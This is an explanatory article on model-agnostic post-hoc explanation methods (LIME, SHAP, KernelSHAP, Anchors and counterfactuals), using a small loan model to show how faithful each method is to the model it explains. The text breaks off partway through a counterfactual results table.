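# Model-agnostic post-hoc explanations: how faithful they are, and how far an explanation can be separated from its model

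## What does it mean to separate an explanation from its model?

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn inputs into outputs, such as a loan application into a score or a photograph into a label. Many of the most accurate models are too large for anyone to follow step by step. Model-agnostic post-hoc explanation is one way to address this. A second program, the explainer, sends inputs to the model, records the outputs, and summarizes the results in a form a person can read, such as a ranked list of features or a short rule. The method is "post-hoc" because the explainer runs after training has finished. It is "model-agnostic" because the explainer needs nothing from inside the model, so it can be applied to a neural network, a forest of a thousand decision trees, or a handwritten formula.

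The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly. In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar (2025) gives linear regression as the simplest case. Training is restricted to models that are linear in their features, so the result has one coefficient per feature to inspect, and the model and its explanation are the same object. Model-agnostic methods add a separate explanation layer on top of the model, and an engineer can replace either layer without changing the other. The distinction between readable models and post-hoc explanations is not always clear, however. Logistic regression usually counts as a readable model, but its users have to convert the coefficients into odds ratios before interpreting them, which is itself a step after training.

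A post-hoc explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, 2026). It can therefore be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does.

### A loan model with four possible inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a model that has two yes/no features, high income and clean repayment history. The lender approves an application when the score reaches 0.6.

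| High income | Clean repayment history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | Approve |

Treating this model as a black box means treating it as only the table. The matching form of access is query access, which lets an auditor choose an input and see the output. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) contrast it with white-box access, which opens up the model's weights and internal activity, and with access to the documents and data behind the model. Query access is weak, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) credits it with two strengths: an auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, and the answers are the ones the system would give in practice.

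Four queries are enough to fill in the whole loan table. An auditor who has made them knows exactly how the model behaves, but can't tell whether a neural network or a lookup table produces the numbers. Realistic models have too many possible inputs to query them all. Thirty yes/no features have more than a billion combinations, so an explainer has to sample. Model-agnostic methods, as Molnar describes them, take a sample of data, change something in it, collect the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results.

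A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as an applicant's score of 0.8, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all applicants. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, 2018) treats these as separate problems.

A common format for local explanations is feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with post-hoc methods, and 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project, far more than had used any other kind of explanation. For the approved applicant, an attribution might divide up the rise from 0.2 to 0.8. High income on its own adds 0.3 and a clean history on its own adds 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, a joint effect called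 an interaction. A list with one number per feature has to allocate that 0.2 among the features, and the table does not determine how.

Another format is the surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box. "Approve applicants who have both" is a surrogate that reproduces all four decisions but gives no scores. "Approve anyone with a clean history" reproduces three of the four, because it also approves applicants with a clean history and a low income, whom the black box rejects. Its fidelity to the decisions is 75% if the four kinds of applicant are equally common, but close to 100% if hardly any applicants have a clean history and a low income.

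### From extracted trees to a principle

Surrogates of this kind are some thirty years old. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree (a flow chart of tests) to imitate a trained neural network. TREPAN first replaces the answers in the training data with the network's own answers, since the network is now the thing to be learned. It then grows the tree one test at a time, always at the point with the most fidelity to gain. Each node *n* of the tree gets the value

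reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

which is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network still disagree. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree deepens, because every test divides the examples further. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and queries the network for the answers. In the experiments at least 1,000 cases stood behind each choice of test, and no tree had more than 15 tests.

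Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test cases that the tree and the network classified the same way. They also reported results for C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, which learned from the data alone.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
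| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The promoter row shows why accuracy cannot be used as a measure of fidelity. The tree is only three points less accurate than the network, yet the two disagree on about one case in seven. The tree must have been right and the network wrong on a good share of those cases, so the tree is a decent classifier but explains the network less well. The procedure does not require a neural network, and Craven and Shavlik remarked that TREPAN could extract trees from other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

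Later work explained single predictions. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed a local explanation vector for any classifier, built from the gradient of the class probability, which measures how fast the probability changes as each feature changes slightly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used coalitional game theory to assign each feature value a contribution, and sampling to avoid a computation that grows exponentially. Molnar, in the *Introduction* to the same textbook, dates the field's sudden growth to around 2015 and says that model-agnostic methods drew particular attention.

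### Five arguments for keeping them apart

Model-agnosticism had been a convenient property of certain techniques until a short workshop paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), made it a principle. The paper argued against the prevailing solution at the time, which was to use only interpretable models.

Ribeiro and colleagues begin with the freedom to choose any model. Their example is sentiment analysis, which predicts whether a sentence is favourable. A short set of rules or a small decision tree can't do this accurately, because the vocabulary is too large and words such as "not" change the meaning of others. Images and sound raise the same problem. A separate explainer lets engineers use whatever model the task needs, and they can at least find out when no readable explanation fits. The value of this freedom depends on how much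 accuracy a readable model would lose, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that in some applications it would lose none. For large language models, Moshkovitz and colleagues still describe post-hoc methods as often the only tools available, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) pursues models that are trained to be readable.

The type of explanation should also be open to choice, because people need different things from it. Someone may want only the part of an image that counts towards a label. A person debugging the model also wants the evidence against that label, and others want to know how the output would change if a feature were different. A reader with training in statistics may cope with a network of probabilities, while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. People also tolerate different amounts of detail. The paper cites one case in which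 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. Designers of an interpretable model must choose one form and one level of detail before training, whereas a separate explainer can produce several forms for the same model.

The third freedom is that an explanation can represent the input differently from the model. Many language models work on embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words but mean nothing to a reader, so even a simple linear model over them is unreadable. An explainer can instead remove words from the original sentence, record how the output changes, and present the result in words. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), describes a case where this approach fails. Explainers for images often work by greying out patches. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, the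 presence or absence of patches cannot account for the label, because the tone covers the whole image.

A separate explainer also makes it easier to switch models. A company that relies on an interpretable model ties itself to one kind of explanation, and it may have to retrain its staff if it switches to a more accurate model. With a separate explainer, the charts look the same as before. However, the explainer may match the new model less well than the old one, and staff could not tell this from the look of the charts. The paper does not discuss this risk.

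The last argument is that a common format makes different models easier to compare. It is hard to compare a set of rules with a tree, and harder still to compare either with a neural network, which has no readable structure. Ribeiro and colleagues take the sentence "This is not bad." and two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on sentence embeddings. Both explanations are bar charts of word weights. The network rates the sentence positive, and its chart gives "not" and "bad" each a positive weight, although only the combination is responsible for the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues present this as a success, and the chart does pick out the right two words, but someone who saw only the chart could reasonably conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise. An experiment in Ribeiro's thesis provides better evidence that comparison works in practice.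 Non-experts had to pick which of two classifiers would do better on new data, and they chose correctly 89% of the time with explanations from LIME, his own explainer, against 68% with a baseline method.

### The condition and the concessions

The freedom to choose a type of explanation is conditional. According to the paper, one can trade fidelity against readability if it is possible to measure how faithful the explanation is to the model. A lender who shortens an explanation from ten features to three needs such a measure to know how much fidelity was lost. Ten years later, this condition often goes unmet in practice. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. Another 23.5% had not evaluated correctness at all, and most of these assumed the explanations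 were right because they fitted expectations.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues more broadly that a separate explanation mechanism has no formal connection to the original model. This goes too far for an explainer that queries the model, since every recorded output is a connection that fidelity can test. But the explainer has no such connection to how the model gets from input to output. Two loan models with the same table of inputs and scores would get the same explanation from the same explainer, even if they compute the scores differently.

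Ribeiro and colleagues concede several difficulties. A model flexible enough for a hard task may be too complex for any readable global explanation. Local explanations are easier to produce, but they may be inconsistent with one another. In the loan model, for example, a clean history adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant with a high income and 0.1 to the score of one without. Two local explanations that give history different weights can both be correct, and a reader who generalises from either will be wrong about the other applicant. Ribeiro's thesis adds another difficulty, the time it takes to query the model. It reports that LIME took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, and around 10 minutes for one large image network.

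The 2016 paper acknowledges that a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal where exact explanations are required for legal or ethical reasons. Lending is plausibly one such setting. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, note that the EU AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk and entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They rate explainers by their potential to meet such duties and warn that a good rating does not prove compliance.

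An explainer's error can be measured when the right answer is known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports such a test on a readable model with exact feature importances. KernelSHAP, an attribution method that only needs to query the model, approached the true ranking slowly. Its rank correlation with that ranking, where 1 means the same order, was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 at every sample size. This may be because it estimates a somewhat different quantity, in which case more samples would not help.

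The remaining concession is that a post-hoc explanation can be hard to act on. Suppose a loan officer thinks that 0.1 is too little credit for a clean history when income is low. If the model is a readable table, someone can edit the entry. Editing an attribution would not change the model, so the officer has to ask for a new one and hope that training corrects the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that one simple form of feedback, removing bad features, worked, but they left stronger forms as a problem that is still open. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that most methods do not specify who may change which parts of a system in response to an explanation, and 38.2% of their respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work.

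## How do LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction?

A feature attribution for the approved loan applicant has to turn four scores into two numbers, one for income and one for repayment history. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs around the input. SHAP treats the score as the joint product of the features and divides it among them by a rule from game theory. But the standard way to estimate SHAP values is also a linear fit, and on the loan model the two methods differ by only 0.05 in total.

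### LIME: a line fitted near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word product review a 0.9 probability of being positive. LIME explains this prediction in five steps.

1. It rewrites the review as a string of ten ones, one for each word. This is the interpretable representation.
2. It makes perturbed copies by choosing at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. Each deleted word becomes a zero in the string.
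3. It turns each string back into text, sends the text to the black box and records the probability.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original review.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the zeros and ones. Copies with a high weight count for more, and only a few words may have a coefficient other than zero.

Those coefficients are the explanation. For images, the ones and zeros stand for patches that LIME leaves alone or greys out. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimization:

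ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the black box, and *G* is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from. For a candidate *g*, the loss *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces *f* near *x*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The explanation ξ(*x*) is the candidate with the lowest total. The function π*ₓ* defines "near". In the linear version,

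*L* = Σ π*ₓ*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with π*ₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²),

where *z*′ is a string of ones and zeros, *z* is the text rebuilt from it, *D* is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The penalty is zero for a model with up to *K* non-zero coefficients and infinite beyond that. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients by least squares.

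In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

LIME leaves the user some freedom at every step, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) points out. For tables of data, LIME's documentation gives these defaults:

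| Choice | Default |
|---|---|
| Number of perturbed samples | 5,000 |
| Features in the explanation (*K*) | 10 |
| Treatment of numerical features | Four bins, cut at the quartiles |
| Distance (*D*) | Euclidean |
| Kernel width (σ) | 0.75 × √(number of features) |
| Simple model | Ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large coefficients |

The bins change what an explanation means. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) examined the default code in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each feature in a perturbed sample, the code picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from it. The linear model is given only whether each value fell in the same bin as the applicant's. The coefficient for income therefore describes the effect of having an income in, say, the 30,000 to 45,000 range compared with any other income. The code also draws each feature separately, so the samples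 lose the correlations in the training data and may include combinations that never occur in reality.

LIME's default neighbourhood is wide. The code weights each sample by exp(−*k* / 2σ²), where *k* is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the applicant's and σ is the kernel width. With four bins, an average sample differs in three quarters of its features, and at the default width its weight is about 0.51, however many features there are. A sample that differs in every feature still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a sample that differs in none. So a default LIME explanation describes the model's behaviour over most of the range of the data, not just near the applicant.

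Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values given enough samples. They also proved that if the black box is linear, the coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features the black box ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. But for decision trees they found artefacts that could mislead a reader, and for certain kernel widths a coefficient can cancel out to zero.

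They also derived what LIME computes when the kernel is very wide. With *p* bins, the coefficient of feature *j* is

*p* / (*p* − 1) × (average score when feature *j* is in the applicant's bin − overall average score).

The same formula applies to the loan model if we treat each yes/no feature as two bins. If the four combinations are equally likely, the average score is 0.45 overall, 0.65 with high income, and 0.55 with a clean history. The coefficients are 2 × (0.65 − 0.45) = 0.4 for income and 2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.2 for history, and the intercept is 0.15.

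| High income | Clean history | Black box | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The line misses every score by 0.05 because it cannot represent the interaction. A narrower kernel improves the fit for the approved applicant but worsens it for the others. At LIME's default width, the coefficients are about 0.42 and 0.22. As the kernel shrinks, they approach 0.5 and 0.3, the amounts this applicant's score would fall if she lost only her high income or only her clean history, respectively. All of these numbers describe the model correctly, but they average over different groups of applicants, depending on the kernel width.

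### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, using the same game theory that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used. In a cooperative game, a group of players earns a joint payoff, and the problem is to divide it fairly. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

The calculation needs a value *v*(*S*) for every set *S* of features, which is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Most models can't run with features missing, so the explainer keeps the applicant's values for the features in *S*, fills in the others from background data, and averages the model's outputs. SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference value or a summary of the data for large ones. Researchers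 disagree about whether the filled-in values should depend on the known ones, which matters whenever features are correlated.

With the four equally likely combinations as background data, the values for the approved applicant are 0.45 for the empty set, 0.65 for income alone, 0.55 for history alone and 0.8 for both. How much a feature adds depends on which features were added before it, so SHAP averages its contribution over all possible orders.

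| Order | Income adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15 |
| History first | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.125 |

The averages are the Shapley values. For *d* features, the general formula for feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds on joining *S*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

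Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the four properties that single this formula out:

- Completeness (or efficiency): the attributions add up to the whole difference between the output and the starting value. Here 0.225 + 0.125 = 0.35, which is 0.8 − 0.45.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
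- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule has all four properties. This follows because any value function is a sum of simple games, each of which is worth a fixed amount when every member of some group is present and nothing otherwise. In such a game, features outside the group get nothing by the dummy property, and its members get equal shares by symmetry and completeness. Linearity then lets us add the shares across games. For the loan applicant, counting from the average of 0.45, income adds 0.20 by itself, history adds 0.10 by itself, and the pair adds another 0.05. Each feature gets half of that 0.05, which gives 0.225 for income and 0.125 for history.

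The equal split therefore comes from the symmetry requirement, not the table of scores. A reader who sees only 0.225 and 0.125 can't tell there was a joint effect.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of requirements. Their main addition is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set. They conclude that any additive method that departs from Shapley values violates either consistency or completeness, which they call local accuracy. LIME's line for the loan model violates completeness because it puts the approved applicant at 0.75.

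Shapley values are unique only for a fixed value function, which includes the background data. If the background is a single applicant with neither feature, income gets 0.4 and history gets 0.2 for the same prediction. These values add up to the rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If the background is an applicant with a high income and a poor history, income gets 0 and history gets 0.3. Each pair of values compares the prediction with a different background, so SHAP values mean little to a reader who does not know which background was used.

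Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. Participants learned about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. With a healthy patient as the reference, SHAP gives each symptom 1. In this task and a similar one about sharing prize money, people's answers matched SHAP much better than the alternatives. This is decent evidence that people find Shapley's division natural, but weaker evidence that it helps them understand a model, because curing either symptom would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5, which a reader would not guess from two positive attributions.

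### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

The Shapley formula requires a value for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. One way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features one at a time in random orders and average how much each feature changes the value. These estimates are correct on average, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

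Lundberg and Lee proposed a second route, KernelSHAP, which they describe as "Linear LIME + Shapley values". It starts from LIME's objective with a linear model over ones and zeros, where a one means that a feature is present. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's proximity weights with

π(*z*′) = (*d* − 1) / [ *C*(*d*, *s*) × *s* × (*d* − *s*) ],

where *s* is the number of features present and *C*(*d*, *s*) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set. In practice the software turns these two cases into fixed conditions: the intercept must equal the average output, and the coefficients must add up to the rest. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over all the sets then returns the Shapley values exactly. Economists had found an equivalent result in 1988.

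In the loan example, those conditions leave only two sets to fit, income alone at 0.65 and history alone at 0.55, which have equal weight. Coefficients of 0.20 and 0.10 would fit both perfectly, but they add up to 0.30 instead of the required 0.35. Least squares adds half of the missing 0.05 to each coefficient, which again gives 0.225 and 0.125.

The ordinary linear fit, with slopes of 0.4 and 0.2, can be put on the same scale by measuring each feature from its average. Each feature averages 0.5 across applicants, so for an applicant with both features, the contributions are 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1.

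| Method | Starting value | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted linear fit | 0.45 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.80 |

LIME's linear fit leaves the last 0.05 of interaction out as error, while SHAP splits it equally between the features. A reader of the LIME explanation can tell that something is missing because the software also returns a score for how well the line fits. SHAP values always add up, so a reader can't tell from their total that anything is missing.

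With more features, the two sets of weights diverge. For ten features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a set of one or nine features and 0.0014 to a set of five. LIME gives the most weight to samples that keep most of the input and the least to those that keep almost none of it. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) considers this choice of weights the main difference between the methods, and Garreau and von Luxburg add that KernelSHAP does not sort values into bins. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods all approximate the black box near the input and differ only in the neighbourhood and loss they use. It also proves that no method can be the best in every neighbourhood.

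In practice, KernelSHAP has to sample sets of features, by default 2*d* + 2,048 per prediction for a model with *d* features. With thirty features, that is 2,108 sets out of more than a billion. Each set requires one run of the model for every row of background data, so 100 rows require 210,800 runs. Since version 0.47, the software has also kept only ten features by default. In a thirty-feature model, a SHAP value of zero may therefore mean only that the feature missed the top ten. Sampling is unnecessary when a model has few features. According to R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP* page, the R version computes exact values for up to eight features, given the background data.

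Better sampling has reduced the error considerably. A common method is to sample each set of features together with its complement, the features left out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for each set and its complement. The loan model has two such differences, 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 and 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. Income gets half their sum, 0.225, and history gets half of 0.35 − 0.10, which is 0.125.

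Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find important interactions and then fits a regression using only the terms that affect these differences. An earlier method, *PolySHAP* (2026), also added interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, but it becomes very slow as the number of terms grows. With about 100 queries per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank of eleven estimators over eight tasks. On a crime dataset with 101 features, its mean squared error relative to the exact Shapley values was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for a refined version of KernelSHAP and 2.7 for random orders. A better estimator gets closer to the exact values, but it doesn't change the background data or the equal split of interactions.

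### Replacing the straight line

More samples would not help LIME with the loan model either, because the error of 0.05 comes from using a straight line. Several researchers have therefore tried nonlinear surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared a linear surrogate, an ordinary decision tree and a tree built from neural-network components. As the black box gained layers, the linear surrogate's fit declined most steeply, and the paper concludes that linear models are fundamentally incapable of approximating such networks. That seems too strong, since most smooth curves are nearly straight over a small enough range, so the linear surrogate's fit depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood.

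Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) support this with measurements in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. On a wine dataset with a simple probabilistic classifier, LIME's typical error in the predicted probability was 0.009 at a kernel width of 0.1 and 0.652 at the default width, which they also consider too large to be truly local. A narrow kernel can therefore keep the line accurate, but the explanation then applies to very few other inputs.

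Shrestha and colleagues' HF-LIME changes how LIME samples points and what model it fits to them. It samples from a ball around the input by choosing a random direction and then a distance, and the kernel sets how likely each distance is. LIME samples widely and then gives distant points less weight. HF-LIME also replaces LIME's linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). A MARS model is a sum of hinges, terms such as max(0, income − 40,000) that stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features.

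They tested HF-LIME on five datasets, with three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. The error is the root mean squared difference between surrogate and black box over 50,000 fresh samples. A third method in the comparison, LEMON, samples from the same kind of ball but keeps the linear surrogate, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. For the credit dataset at LIME's default width, the errors were:

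| Black box | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.405 | 0.237 | 0.196 |
| Random forest | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Neural network | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

Over all the experiments, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% below LIME's and 32% below LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, so most of the improvement comes from the sampling and a smaller part from the hinges. For the neural network in the table, the hinges barely reduced the error. In a few cases they increased it. On breast cancer data, again with a neural network and the default width, the error was 0.228 for LEMON and 0.287 for HF-LIME. The comparison also somewhat favours both newer methods, because the test samples came from the same ball-shaped distribution as their training samples.

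A MARS surrogate is harder to read than a linear one. A linear surrogate gives each feature a single number that applies throughout the neighbourhood. With hinges, the effect of income depends on which side of each threshold the applicant falls and, if hinges are multiplied together, on her other features too. Shrestha and colleagues say that MARS keeps "about the same level of interpretability" as linear regression, but they did not test this on readers. They warn that a quadratic surrogate, another non-linear replacement, may be harder to interpret.

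HF-LIME can still produce an ordinary list of features by adding up the coefficients of all the terms that involve each one. But the published formula ignores the value of the hinge, so a term that is zero for this applicant, because her income is below the threshold, would still count in full. The list also leaves out the thresholds, which made the surrogate more accurate, so the low error applies to the full set of hinges and not to the summary that most people would read.

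The loan model shows the same trade-off on a small scale. With one product term added, the surrogate becomes

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × income + 0.1 × history + 0.2 × income × history,

which reproduces all four scores exactly. It also needs four numbers to do so, as many as the table it explains. A model with thirty features has 435 possible pairs.

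## How do rules, counterfactuals and whole-model summaries work?

LIME and SHAP give each feature a number, but these numbers do not show that loan approval requires both a high income and a clean history. Other explainers return a rule, an altered input, a curve or a small tree. Some of these show the joint requirement explicitly, while others obscure it by averaging.

### Anchors: conditions that are enough for a prediction

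Two years after LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost always fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Two numbers describe a rule *A* for an input *x*:

- Precision is the share of perturbed inputs meeting *A* for which the black box gives the same prediction as for *x*.
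- Coverage is the share of all perturbed inputs that meet *A*.

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, the one with the largest coverage wins:

maximize coverage(*A*) subject to *P*(precision(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is there because the explainer can only estimate precision from samples. For the approved loan applicant, with the four combinations equally likely, the candidates are:

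| Rule for "approve" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.25 | 1 |
| High income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High income and clean history | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last is an anchor, and it shows the interaction directly. Similarly, the anchor for the sentence "This movie is not bad" is the pair "not" and "bad", with no separate weight for either word.

An anchor is sufficient for the prediction but may not be necessary. For the applicant with neither feature, "low income" guarantees refusal, and so does "poor history". The two rules have the same precision and coverage, but the search returns only one of them. An applicant who sees only "low income" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a higher income would get her the loan.

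The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the explainer builds each rule one condition at a time. To estimate a candidate rule's precision, it holds the rule's conditions fixed, fills in the other features and queries the model. For tables, it takes all the filled-in values from a single row of real data. For text, it replaces the remaining words with similar words of the same part of speech.

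A sampling algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which candidates get more queries. It keeps a confidence range for each candidate's precision and repeatedly samples the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the leader's lower limit is above the rival's upper limit, within a tolerance of 0.1. The search carries the ten best candidates forward at each stage, because a search that kept only one could never undo an early mistake. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that for text, the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the most coverage, which takes a lot of computation to calculate. Explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier inputs.

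Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with simulated users on three datasets and three kinds of model. A user who applied an anchor wherever its conditions held predicted the model's output correctly 93% to 99.7% of the time. A user who applied a LIME explanation to every case was right 66% to 81% of the time. But a single anchor applied to just 1.1% to 28.6% of cases.

They then asked 26 students to predict the models' outputs on new cases, with "I don't know" as an option. One model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000:

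| Explanations seen | Correct, of those answered | Answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 100% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |

The accuracy results are less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. After two explanations, LIME users were about as accurate as anchor users on this dataset and answered more questions. On a second dataset, about re-arrest, LIME users were right only 72.9% of the time, compared with 95.8% for anchor users. The clearest advantages of anchors are that users can tell when a rule doesn't apply and need much less time to use it.

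Anchors become long near a decision boundary. For one man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve features. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same new case, because an anchor doesn't have to hold for every case it covers.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest input with a different outcome

The refused applicant with neither feature may care more about what would reverse the refusal than about what guaranteed it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations that tell people what would have changed the decision, partly with European data-protection law in mind. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. In the loan model, the refused applicant with a high income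 only needs a clean history, which would raise her score from 0.5 to 0.8. The applicant with neither feature needs both a high income and a clean history.

Finding a counterfactual is an optimization problem. Training a network adjusts the weights to suit the data, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the search adjusts the input:

min over *x*′, max over λ of [ λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′) ]

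Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ the counterfactual, *y*′ the desired score and *d* a distance. The explainer solves for *x*′, increases λ to give more weight to reaching the desired score, and repeats until the score is close enough to *y*′. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that follows the network's gradients. A strictly model-agnostic version can only query the model, which doesn't provide gradients, so it has to estimate them from many small changes to the input or search by trial and error.

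The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues recommend

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*,

where MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of how much it usually varies. Dividing by it puts features with different units on a common scale. Absolute differences also tend to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, while squared differences spread small changes over many.

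They demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted first-year law-school grades from previous grades (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and race. They asked what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to be exactly average.

| Distance | Student with GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0 | Student with GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 |
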